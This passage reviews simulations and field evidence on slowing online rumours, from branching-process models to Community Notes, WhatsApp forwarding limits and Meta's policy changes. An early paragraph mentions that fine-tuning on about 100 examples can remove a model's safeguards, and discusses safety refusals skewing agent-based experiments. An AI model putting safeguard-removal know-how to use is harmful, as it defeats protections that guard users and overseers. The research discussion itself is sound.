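Simulations of real rumours have the same problem. If the training data include reports on the Southport attack, an agent playing a user on the day of the attack may draw on the later finding that the name circulating online was false. The problem is worse when newer models simulate past events, because their training data extend to a later date.

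Safety training can also distort results by making agents refuse to take part, especially if they refuse more often in one condition than in another. Suppose 100 agents see a false rumour without a label and 20 share it. Another 100 see it with a label that has no effect on the people they represent, so 20 of them should share it too, but the word "false" makes the model refuse in 10 of those cases. The label would then appear to halve sharing. Bose found uneven refusals of this kind when gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups. Adding a one-sentence persona sharply reduced the refusals, but it also changed the behaviour that Bose was trying to measure.

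Newer models do not always refuse less than older ones. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was much more reluctant to promote conspiracy theories than the older GPT-4o, though other new models were not. That makes GPT-5.2 a poor choice for playing someone who spreads rumours. Researchers can fine-tune a model to refuse less, and Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that 100 or fewer examples can be enough to remove its safeguards.

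## Simulated interventions: what models predict would slow a rumour

An intervention is any measure meant to reduce the spread of a rumour or belief in it. A platform can delete posts, ban accounts, attach labels or show posts to fewer people. It can also nudge users, for example by asking them to think about accuracy before they share. The best-known predictions about platform interventions come from models without language-model agents. Researchers fit a few equations to the record of a real rumour, or replay it post by post, and work out what would have happened if the platform had intervened.

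### Rerunning the rumours of the 2020 US election

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled the spread of false and misleading stories on Twitter around the 2020 US election, such as the claim that marker pens had invalidated ballots. They found 544 bursts of posting about 430 stories. Their model worked well enough for 454 of the bursts, which contained about 10.4 million posts.

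The model is a branching process that divides time into five-minute intervals:

$$\mathbb{E}[y_t]=e^{\alpha+\beta v_{t-1}}$$

The model recalculates *v* at every step:

$$v_t=x_{t-1}+\delta e^{-\lambda t}\,v_{t-1},\qquad\text{where}\quad x_{t-1}=\log\sum_{j}F_{j,t-1}$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the number of posts in interval *t*, and *F<sub>j</sub>* is the number of followers of each account that posted. The model takes the logarithm of the summed follower counts and adds it to the attention left from earlier intervals, which fades at a rate set by δ and λ. The total, *v*, is the story's "virality", which the first equation converts into an expected number of new posts. The researchers fitted the parameters to each burst separately, then changed the model to represent different interventions.

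| Measure | Predicted fall in posts |
|---|---|
| Delete everything about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Delete everything after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

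The first three rows assume that the platform acts on every false story. If it caught one in five, chosen at random, deletion after 30 minutes would reduce the total by only about 19%. Half an hour is also very little time to establish that a story is false. In Tarnley, the water company published its results more than eight hours after Dana's post.

Without any intervention, the model produced 10.8 million posts, close to the real total. This match is limited evidence of the model's accuracy, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues gave it the follower counts of the accounts that had really posted in each interval. They also capped each interval at twice the real number of posts, to stop rare runs from growing out of control. They acknowledge that only Twitter could have tested the predicted effects, by introducing the measures in some places and not in others.

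### Why does a 10% cut remove almost half the posts?

The third row of the table describes a "circuit breaker", which slows a fast-growing story without deleting it, for example by no longer recommending it. Cutting virality by 10% is about four-fifths as effective as deleting everything at the same moment. The paper calls a 10% cut in virality small, but it is much larger than a 10% cut in views.

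Virality sits in an exponent. Suppose that βv equals 5 in some interval. A 10% cut lowers it to 4.5, which multiplies the expected number of posts by

$$\frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{5}}=e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$$

if α is unchanged. So 39% of the posts disappear in that interval alone. With a starting value of 2 the loss would be 18%, and with 8 it would be 55%. The missing posts also add no followers to later virality, so the loss carries over into the following intervals.

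Virality is also a sum of logarithms. If the accounts that post in one interval have 100,000 followers between them, taking 10% off the logarithm has the same effect as reducing the followers to

$$100{,}000^{0.9}\approx31{,}600$$

To match the first measure at 10%, the platform would have to hide the posts from 68% of the 100,000 followers. The researchers simulated a nudge by reducing the follower count itself, so a 10% nudge leaves 90,000 followers and is much weaker. A platform that showed a story to 10% fewer people should expect a result closer to the nudge's, and a smaller effect than that if it waited four hours.

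### Bans and the users who remain

Twitter removed accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and 1,504 accounts in the election data had disappeared by late that month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that removing these accounts from the simulation reduced posts by 30%, but they give a credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate lies outside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers is wrong and the 30% is unreliable.

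The estimate for banning verified accounts after three false stories also has a wide interval, from 2.3% to 23%. Applying the rule by follower count instead of verified status made a large difference only when it covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which would mean banning tens of thousands of people. Any post about a false story counts as a strike, including a quote tweet (a repost with the user's own comment), so a journalist who debunked three rumours that way could lose her account.

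These simulations let a ban reduce other people's later posts but never increase them. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested what happens when the remaining users can make up for the lost posts. They used SimSoM, an agent-based model in which simple agents post or reshare from a feed, and adjusted it to match 819,952 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines. They then used four methods to rank users by how much low-quality content they seemed to spread, and tried two ways of removing those at the top, deleting their activity from a finished run and banning them while the simulation was running.

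Deleting banned users' activity after the run significantly overstated the benefit of bans when the ranking method was good at finding spreaders. When the bans happened during the run, the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts, which partly offset the reduction. This is a reasonable warning about studies that subtract banned users from old data. But SimSoM sets each agent's level of activity regardless of what is in its feed, so an agent that loses one source of posts will share something else, whereas real users might post less.

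Field studies of Twitter's moderation also have mixed results. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Banning Fake News Traffickers Online Improved Public Discourse* (2024) reports that followers of banned accounts posted less misinformation after the bans. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that several groups of vaccine-sceptical accounts became more viral despite the platform's efforts.

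The paper's most encouraging result, a 53.3% reduction from the modest combination of policies, depends heavily on bans, whose effect is its least certain part. The combination applies circuit breakers to 5% of content after two hours and deletes a fifth of that content after four. It also adds a 10% nudge, keeps the earlier bans, and applies the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. Circuit breakers and deletion affect so little content that they can't contribute more than about five percentage points, and the nudge alone gives a 26.4% reduction. If the effects multiply, the bans must cut what remains by about a third to reach 53.3%.

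### Fewer retweets or fewer views?

Tokita and colleagues, in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, were much more pessimistic about measures that discourage sharing. They replayed the real tweets about their 37 false or misleading articles and counted receptive users, those exposed to an article who would probably believe it.

The simulation of friction, such as extra clicks before a retweet, deleted each retweet with a probability of 75%, along with any later retweets that descended from it. Even with no delay, this reduced the number of receptive users by an average of only 16.5%. The simulation of fact-check labels assumed 25% fewer retweets and 17% less belief, which reduced the number by 22.4%. About three-quarters of that reduction comes from the assumed fall in belief, and the loss of retweets removes only about 6.5% of the receptive users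 who remain.

Making posts less visible worked better. The number of receptive users fell by up to 21.7% when each user was 25% less likely to see a post about the article, and by up to 68.2% when each was 75% less likely. The reductions are slightly smaller than the cuts in visibility because someone who misses one post may see another. Tokita and colleagues took the figures for friction and labels from experiments, but they chose the two visibility levels for ease of comparison because they found no public study of the real effect. A platform's downranking may therefore not reduce visibility by as much as 75%.

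#### Why the two simulations disagree

A 20% nudge cuts posts by 40.3% in one simulation, while a 75% cut in retweeting reduces receptive users by only 16.5% in the other. Much of the difference arises because the researchers counted posts in the first and receptive users in the second. Suppose a politician with 900,000 followers posts a false story, and 100 people retweet it to 1,000 other followers each. Everyone follows only one of these accounts, and every follower sees the post unless the platform hides it.

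| | Posts | People who see the story |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 101 | 1,000,000 |
| Friction stops 75 retweets | 26 | 925,000 |
| Each person is 75% less likely to see a post | 101 | 250,000 |

Friction removes 74% of the posts but only 7.5% of the audience. It therefore looks better than reduced visibility if a researcher counts posts, but worse if they count viewers. Viewers are the better measure if the aim is to prevent false beliefs. Tokita and colleagues attribute friction's small effect on audience size partly to large accounts, which had often shared the articles first and whose original tweets stayed up.

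The researchers also assumed different amounts of feedback. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, a smaller audience now leads to fewer posts of every kind later, including original posts by people who never retweeted anyone. Tokita and colleagues removed only the retweets they had traced to a deleted one. They used follower lists and timestamps to trace them, so they may have missed some. They kept other people's separate tweets of the same link.

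For visibility, they assumed that reducing it would not affect sharing, so a user who no longer saw the article still retweeted it in the simulation if she had retweeted it in reality. The 68.2% figure is therefore probably too low for a platform that could cut visibility by 75%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues probably err in the other direction. They left out the bursts that their model fitted badly and the stories about Dominion voting machines, which were discussed heavily online for long periods. They also expected the model to fail for stories that received a lot of news coverage. If people are posting because they saw something on television, making earlier tweets less visible won't stop them. In the remaining stories, earlier posts predict later ones well, so the simulated measures may look more effective than they would be for rumours in general.

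### The 5G conspiracy theory

Both of those simulations cover stories that spread within hours or days. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021), in *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, studied a slower rumour, which blamed 5G mobile phone networks for causing or worsening COVID-19. It appeared on Twitter in late January 2020 and peaked in early April, around the time supporters were attacking phone masts in Britain. The researchers counted 5,611 uses of ten hashtags, such as #5gkills, excluding retweets.

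They fitted an epidemic model to these counts. Susceptible people (*S*) have not yet posted in support of the theory, infected people (*I*) have, and the rest have lost interest or were never receptive. Fact-checking moves susceptible people straight into the last group at rate γ, and deletion moves infected people there at rate ζ:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{\beta SI}{N}-\gamma S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\beta SI}{N}-(\alpha+\zeta)I$$

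The fitted population *N* is about 10,000 people, of whom 7,061 are susceptible at the start. Without countermeasures, 77% of the susceptible people eventually post. The table shows how that share changes with the strongest measures the researchers tried: fact-checking that persuades about 5% of susceptible people a week, and deletion that stops about 25% of believers a week.

| Start of measures | Fact-checking | Deletion | Both |
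|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the first post | 16% | 54% | 3% |
| Six weeks after the first post | 43% | 55% | 22% |

When both measures started only two weeks before the peak, 41% still posted. Fact-checking on its own was almost useless by then.

The fitted rates explain why deletion is so weak here. With β = 0.3 and α = 0.11 per day, each believer initially recruits

$$\frac{\beta S}{\alpha N}=\frac{0.3\times7{,}061}{0.11\times9{,}999}\approx1.9$$

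others. Deleting at 25% a week adds about 0.036 to α and lowers this to about 1.5, so the theory still spreads. Deletion would have to stop roughly 10% of believers a day to prevent growth. Fact-checking works on a much larger group. In the first week it persuades about 350 people who might otherwise have joined in, at a time when there are still only a few believers whose posts the platform could delete.

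That advantage depends on an optimistic assumption. Kauk and colleagues model fact-checking like a vaccine. Each week it persuades a fixed share of the people who might believe the theory, and none of them ever changes their mind. They acknowledge that they chose the rates arbitrarily, because nobody knows how well fact-checking works. If it persuaded 1% a week instead of 5%, it would look much less effective.

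The data are also weak, because some people used the hashtags to mock the theory and Twitter was already deleting some posts that called for attacks on masts. The model underestimated the April peak and missed the smaller revivals that followed. Its results are better evidence that timing can matter than that a particular amount of fact-checking would have stopped the rumour.

### Changing the platform instead of the rumour

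A platform might not need to identify false posts if a different feed made rumours less likely to take off. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested six redesigns on a simulated network of 500 language-model agents, with personas drawn from a survey of American voters. Agents could post about news headlines, repost and follow one another. Each feed had ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from strangers.

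On the unchanged platform, about 92% of follows were between agents in the same political group, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. Agents with stronger party loyalties had slightly more followers. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Redesign | Most followers | Most reposts | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Partisan agents gained influence |
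| Popular posts less visible | 132 | 121 | Political separation unchanged |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Constructive posts first | 168 | 180 | Partisan agents lost influence; attention slightly more unequal |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | Little change |

The feed changes applied only to posts from strangers. Putting constructive posts first reduced political separation the most, but about 87% of follows were still within the same group. Larooij and Törnberg made the redesigns more extreme than a commercial platform would accept, so they treat the effects as upper limits. They suggest that the problems may come from how reposting builds the network rather than from ranking software.

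Their own results partly contradict this. They describe the basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, yet half of every feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for their popularity. Removing the preference for popular posts cut the highest number of reposts by three-quarters. Ranking evidently caused much of the inequality in attention, though not the political separation. The simulation may exaggerate that separation, because language-model agents tend to follow the attitudes in their personas too closely.

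The experiment tested the structure of a network and did not follow a rumour or record whether posts were true. Showing the newest posts first greatly reduced the maximum number of reposts but left the average unchanged at 1.1. The agents shared as much as before but spread their shares over more posts. This suggests that a rumour, if it behaved like any other post on such a platform, would be less likely to spread very widely but no less likely to be passed on.

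Platforms could also promote accurate news. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 language-model agents feeds of 40 real tweets. In the ordinary feed, 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows involved news. When two posts from reliable outlets replaced random ones, the share rose to 7.6%. Moving those two posts to first and third place raised it to 40.8%, while displaying them under celebrities' names gave 15.0%.

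Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier experiment with people. The much larger effect of moving news to the top was not checked in this way, and there is reason to doubt its size. Each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt, so the result depends on how a language model handles the beginning of a long text, whereas people overlook lower posts because they stop scrolling. The simulation also measured only engagement with news, so it can't show whether seeing more news makes people less likely to believe or share a rumour.

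### Which predictions survive a change of model?

The value of acting early is the most robust finding, because it appears in models with very different assumptions and outcomes.

| Simulated measure | Outcome | Earlier action | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Bak-Coleman and colleagues) | Posts about the story | 94% fewer, after 30 minutes | 56% fewer, after four hours |
| Heavy visibility reduction (Tokita and colleagues) | Receptive users | At least 60% fewer, within an hour | At most 25% fewer, after more than ten hours |
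| Strong fact-checking (Kauk and colleagues) | People who post in support | 79% fewer, after two weeks | 44% fewer, after six weeks |

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, found the same pattern for illegal content, using another version of SimSoM on part of a real Twitter follower network. In the simulations, removing posts within hours greatly reduced how many people saw them, while removing them after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. Delays of that length were typical in records from five major platforms. Illegal posts may spread differently from rumours, but removing any post after it has reached most of its audience does little to reduce exposure.

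How early an intervention must come depends on the rumour. A two-week delay would be far too late for the election stories but was acceptable for the 5G theory, which took ten weeks to peak. Deleting 5G posts worked about as well after six weeks as after two, because most of the spread was still to come. For a popular news article, waiting the hours that a Community Note usually takes would lose much of the benefit of intervening, and waiting the days that fact-checkers usually need would lose nearly all of it.

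Coverage also matters in every model, because a measure that misses most rumours can't reduce the total much. Combinations beat single measures in both studies that tried them, but this is less informative than it seems. Adding a measure nearly always helps in these models because the equations contain almost no way for one measure to undermine another. On a real platform, for example, a ban might make the banned person's followers distrust the fact-checks.

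The ranking of measures depends on how each is applied, which outcome is counted and what the model assumes. Deletion looks excellent when the platform removes a whole story at once, but poor when it stops a quarter of believers a week. Discouraging retweets looks powerful when measured by posts, but weak when measured by viewers. Bans look better when the remaining users can't make up for those removed. A platform choosing between two measures therefore has to decide which outcome it cares about, then find out how strongly its own version of each measure changes behaviour. It can't get the size of that change from these models, because the researchers had to supply it as an input.

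The simulations also leave out mistakes, because they apply each measure only to stories already judged false. Acting faster or more harshly therefore has no downside in them. A real platform that acts within half an hour does so before most fact-checks exist, and will act against some true posts. This is a reason to use reversible measures first. If Tarnley's platform had slowed every fast-growing post about tap water at eight in the morning, it could have lifted the limit when the laboratory results arrived. In the meantime, though, fewer residents would have learned that the water was brown.

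## Platform policy: how predictions compare with measures in use

Platforms have tried most of these measures on real users. There is good public evidence about volunteer-written notes but much less about the other measures, partly because only the companies can run proper experiments on their users.

### Volunteers' notes on X

X publishes a Community Note only if enough volunteers who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them.

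For each of these posts, the researchers built a "synthetic control", an estimate of what would have happened without the note. They averaged posts whose proposed notes had never appeared, weighting them so that the average closely matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts until its note appeared. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the note.

| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall in the post's total |
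|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The values in the second column are much lower because the notes came late. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts a typical post would have received had already happened by then.

Raters had not agreed on the comparison posts, so the claims in those posts may have been less clearly false. The results were similar when the researchers used only posts whose proposed notes had scored well, which makes a serious bias less likely. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used a different method on 237,677 cascades and estimated that notes reduced the later spread of misleading posts by 62.0%. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts.

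#### How do these results compare with the simulations?

Contagion models predict that a measure will reduce total sharing by more than it reduces each person's willingness to share, because every missing repost also removes the reposts it would have led to. The field results fit this prediction. In X's own experiment, people who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts, while Slaughter and colleagues found a 46% fall in reposts across the platform. The amplification was somewhat larger in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, where a 20% cut in sharing led to a 40% fall in posts. The two field figures come from different periods and samples, so they support the direction of the prediction more than its size.

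Tokita and colleagues' simulation also came close to what happened on X. It predicted that 25% fewer retweets would reduce the number of receptive users reached by only about 6.5%, so the audience would shrink about a quarter as much as the sharing. On X, the fall in views was 29% of the fall in reposts. The agreement may be partly luck, since X's ranking software may also have shown the posts to fewer people once they got fewer likes.

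Delay limited the notes much as the models predict.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

For almost two days, later notes were only slightly less persuasive to the people who saw them, but far fewer people were left to persuade. Notes that appeared after 47 hours had no detectable effect on reposts, and views of those posts grew 13.6% more than expected, so a late note may draw attention to a post that people had forgotten. These are associations, because posts that get notes quickly probably differ from others in ways besides timing.

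Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains than comparison posts that had grown by the same amount. They had to infer the chains, but did so for both groups of posts. Simple contagion models would not have predicted the shorter chains, because in these models lower infectiousness leaves the mix of cascade shapes at any given size unchanged. Notes may have more influence on people who receive a post through reshares than on the author's own followers, who are more likely to agree with the author. A simulation that gives each rumour a single infectiousness that applies to everyone would miss this difference.

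#### Most false posts never get a note

Only about 11.5% of proposed notes on X are published, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 20.5% of the X posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. If notes cut the total reposts of the posts they appear on by 11.6%, and posts with and without notes were equally popular, they would have prevented about 2.4% of the reposts of all the X posts the bureau checked. The true figure may be higher, because X has sped up its notes since 2023 and now copies them to posts that reuse the same image or link.

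*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the same researchers found a large effect on individual posts but, in another analysis, no effect on engagement with misinformation. Low coverage could explain this apparent contradiction, since a note can greatly reduce the spread of one post while the programme barely changes the total spread of misinformation.

Notes can also go unseen when they are most needed. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the British think tank Demos that notes were largely invisible to users during the riots after the Southport attack.

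### Labels, prompts, reduced visibility and bans

Experiments have found that professional fact-checkers' labels reduce people's stated belief in false posts and their stated willingness to share them. The effect of labels is harder to measure on real platforms. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how far volunteers rely on professional fact-checkers, describes how Facebook attached fact-checks to posts rated false, altered or partly false and also showed those posts to fewer people. Researchers therefore can't use data on the posts' spread to separate the effect of the label from that of reduced visibility.

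Simulations predict large benefits from demoting false posts, which makes them less visible, but little is publicly known about the real effect. Demotion may explain why false posts on Facebook spread slowly in 2020, but González-Bailón and colleagues had no comparison group of similar false posts that were not demoted. In 2025, Meta stopped demoting posts on the basis of fact-checks in the United States but continued in Europe. It could now produce better evidence by comparing how far similar false posts spread in both places before and after the change.

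Accuracy prompts, which remind people to think about accuracy, have had small effects in large randomised trials. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested them as adverts in an experiment with about 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had recently shared misinformation, the adverts reduced the proportion who shared more of it in the next hour by 2.6%. In a smaller trial on Twitter, the reductions were 3.7% to 6.3%.

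In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, a nudge that cuts sharing by 10% reduces total posts by 26%. If a real nudge cuts sharing by 3% and the model amplifies that in the same proportion, total posts would fall by about 8%. Prompts still have an advantage, which is that a platform can use them without waiting for a fact-check, because nobody has to identify the rumour first.

The best-known evidence on bans is the fall in misinformation among followers of the accounts that Twitter removed in January 2021. Simulations also predict a fall. The remaining users may have partly made up for the banned ones, as in Verdolotti and colleagues' simulation, but not enough to cancel out the fall. However, the attack on the US Capitol may also have made people more cautious about what they posted, and the bans came too soon afterwards to separate the two effects. A ban also can't undo the spread of a rumour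 that is already circulating, so its main benefit is to limit the next one.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp originally let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. It later reduced the limit to 20 chats, and then to five, after national governments demanded action against false rumours.

De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) modelled the five-chat limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, when it was already in force. They said no study had yet investigated its effect. They had joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and collected the messages posted there around national elections. They treated two groups as connected if they shared a member. The Indian network contained 5,839 groups and 362,739 users.

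In the simulation, one randomly chosen user starts with a false message. Everyone in a group that receives it is exposed, and some members forward it to other groups, up to the forwarding limit. Lower limits slowed the message, but a very viral one could still reach the whole network. The researchers describe spread up to ten times slower in their results section, but in their conclusion they mention delays up to 100 times longer than under the original limit of 256.

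The failure to stop the message comes partly from the model's assumptions. In the basic version, nobody loses interest, so even a very slow message eventually reaches everyone who is connected. In another version, the message expires. With a limit of five chats, a message that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps usually reached nearly all of them. But these runs assumed a 10% probability of sharing, which is high, given that people had posted nearly 80% of the real images only once.

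A simple calculation shows why that probability matters. If each group has *m* members, a proportion *s* of them forward the message, and each forwards it to φ new groups, then every group that receives it passes it to an average of

$$R=m\,s\,\varphi$$

others. The message dies out if *R* is below 1. The table assumes groups of 40.

| Members who forward the message | Limit of 20 chats | Limit of 5 chats | Limit of 1 chat |
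|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 4 |

In theory, a forwarding limit of five groups stops a mildly interesting rumour that would have spread under a limit of 20, but it doesn't stop a highly alarming one. This prediction exaggerates the effect of the limits, because few people forward a message to the maximum number of groups.

WhatsApp said in April 2020 that the five-chat limit had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. That month it introduced a stricter limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Within weeks, the company reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%.

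Both results are in the direction that would be expected from the model, but neither tests its main prediction, about how quickly a message spreads and how many people it eventually reaches. The company counted true and false messages together and had no comparison group. It also could not count people who copied the text into a new message instead of forwarding it. Because the messages are encrypted, outsiders can't check how far any particular rumour went.

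There seems to be no public evidence that the model influenced either decision. The five-chat limit came before the paper. De Freitas Melo and colleagues recommended temporarily restricting the forwarding of suspect content, and the 2020 rule is similar. But WhatsApp could easily have thought of that rule independently.

Forwarding limits avoid the delay that weakens notes, because they apply from the first message and don't require anyone to decide what is false. But because they don't separate true messages from false ones, they slow accurate warnings as much as rumours.

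### Corrections written by AI

Pre-bunking means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. Experts need a long time to write a good warning for every new rumour, so researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Caltech and Cambridge tested whether a language model could write them. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes the published study, and *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version that gives the details.

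Before the 2024 US election, researchers randomly assigned 4,293 registered voters to one of five false rumours, such as hacked voting machines or widespread voter fraud. Some participants first read an AI-written article that warned them about the rumour and gave the facts. The others read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from one on the news site Breitbart.

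On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about remote work, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the warning. The warning made a difference of about half a point, mostly by preventing a rise in belief and only slightly by lowering it. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. It was smaller a week later but still statistically significant.

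The warning also protected people's confidence in the accuracy of the national vote count by about 0.19 points. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* suggests that this effect was still measurable a week later, but in the earlier version of the study it had lost statistical significance by then.

Warning articles that humans had reviewed worked no better than those the AI had written alone. But humans had refined the AI's instructions and supplied official information about election security, so people may not need to check every article if they prepare the system well. The experiment was a survey in which people read the warning just before the false article. On a real platform, many people would scroll past the warning or see it only after the rumour. The study also didn't measure sharing.

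The experiment supports the idea that an early warning can help, but the effect was small and faded over time, whereas Kauk and colleagues assumed permanent immunity in their simulation.

X already uses AI to write Community Notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, cites a count in which eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents X's system, reports that human volunteers still decide which notes appear and that AI notes have improved speed and coverage.

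*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports less progress on speed. AI can write a note in seconds, but people still have to rate it. In the paper's field test, approved AI notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be approved, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes, partly because the timing rules for submitting notes put the AI at a disadvantage. Raters approved 13.1% of the AI writer's notes and 18.0% of human ones, although the AI did better than 85% of individual human writers.

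### Who could use a simulation?

A platform can usually learn more from testing a measure on some of its users than from simulating it. But if half of the users in a test see a label and share less, the other half will also see fewer reshares, so comparing the two groups may understate the label's total effect. A simulation fitted to the test results could estimate what would happen if everyone saw the label.

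Regulators are another possible audience for simulations. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, public debate and public health. They must also do so before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and independent auditors check whether they comply. The Act does not require platforms to run simulations or to remove false posts that are legal, but a platform could offer a simulation as evidence that changing its feed would reduce a risk.

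Enforcement of the Act is uneven. The European Commission had not updated its election guidelines by 2 December 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Unfounded claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation that fact-checkers debunked around Spain's election on 29 November, yet the Spanish regulator lacked the power to press platforms to act. An earlier issue of the EU DisinfoLab newsletter describes the Commission's own enforcement as understaffed.

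### Meta's move away from fact-checkers

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States, and replaced them with its own version of Community Notes that spring. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the feature has fully launched only in the United States. Meta has started testing it in 16 Latin American countries, where it will keep its fact-checkers until it is confident that notes work well. Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

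The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has urged the company not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). In an earlier opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the board questioned whether notes could do much about harmful misinformation, because they appear late and few are published. It also recommended that Meta delay introducing them in some countries, such as those in conflict or with a history of organised disinformation campaigns.

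It is hard to tell how much coverage has changed. Mündges compares more than 50,000 notes published in the United States over a year and a half with 49.3 million items that carried fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. He attributes the gap to Meta automatically copying labels to matching posts, while each copy of a post needs its own note. Meta partly contradicts this on its page, where it says it adds notes to nearly identical posts when contributors agree. If the 50,000 figure counts notes written rather than posts that carry them, the comparison exaggerates the gap.

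A Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis that notes appear on twice as many US posts a day as fact-checks did. Yet Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had checked. Both figures could be right if volunteers mostly choose different posts from professionals. In that case, many claims that fact-checkers consider worth debunking get no note.

Ending demotion may matter more than changing who writes the correction, because a note doesn't affect how widely Meta shows a post. If Tokita and colleagues' simulation is even roughly right, Meta has dropped the more effective part of its old system.

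Notes also depend on the professional fact-checkers they are replacing. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that about one in twenty notes on X cites a fact-checking organisation, and that the share is higher on sensitive subjects. The 2025 study of volunteers' reliance on fact-checkers cites a survey in which 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to reduce their output because of Meta's decision, and 8% thought they might close.

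### The free-expression objection

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the end of the company's US fact-checking as a return to free expression, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. The objection to suppressing false claims is that whoever does it will sometimes suppress true ones, through error, political bias or government pressure. Users may not notice, because a demoted post looks to its author like one that nobody found interesting.

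Defenders reply that many of these measures leave the post up. A note or a label adds information, and readers can ignore it. The Oversight Board thinks notes could enhance freedom of expression if they were fast and numerous enough and resisted manipulation. Limits on forwarding apply to every message, so nobody has to judge what is true. Defenders also point out that a ranked feed already favours some posts over others, so leaving a viral falsehood at the top is a choice by the platform.

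That last point doesn't justify every demotion, because ranking posts by popularity is different from penalising a particular claim. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this concern by requiring platforms that restrict a post's visibility to tell the user, give reasons and allow a complaint.

The objection is therefore strong against deletions, bans and secret demotion, especially when nobody yet knows whether the claim is true, but weak against notes, labels and general limits on forwarding. The measures that interfere least with speech also seem to reduce a rumour's audience least. Notes on X reduced total views by 5.5%, while the strongest cut in visibility that Tokita and colleagues simulated reduced receptive users by up to 68%.

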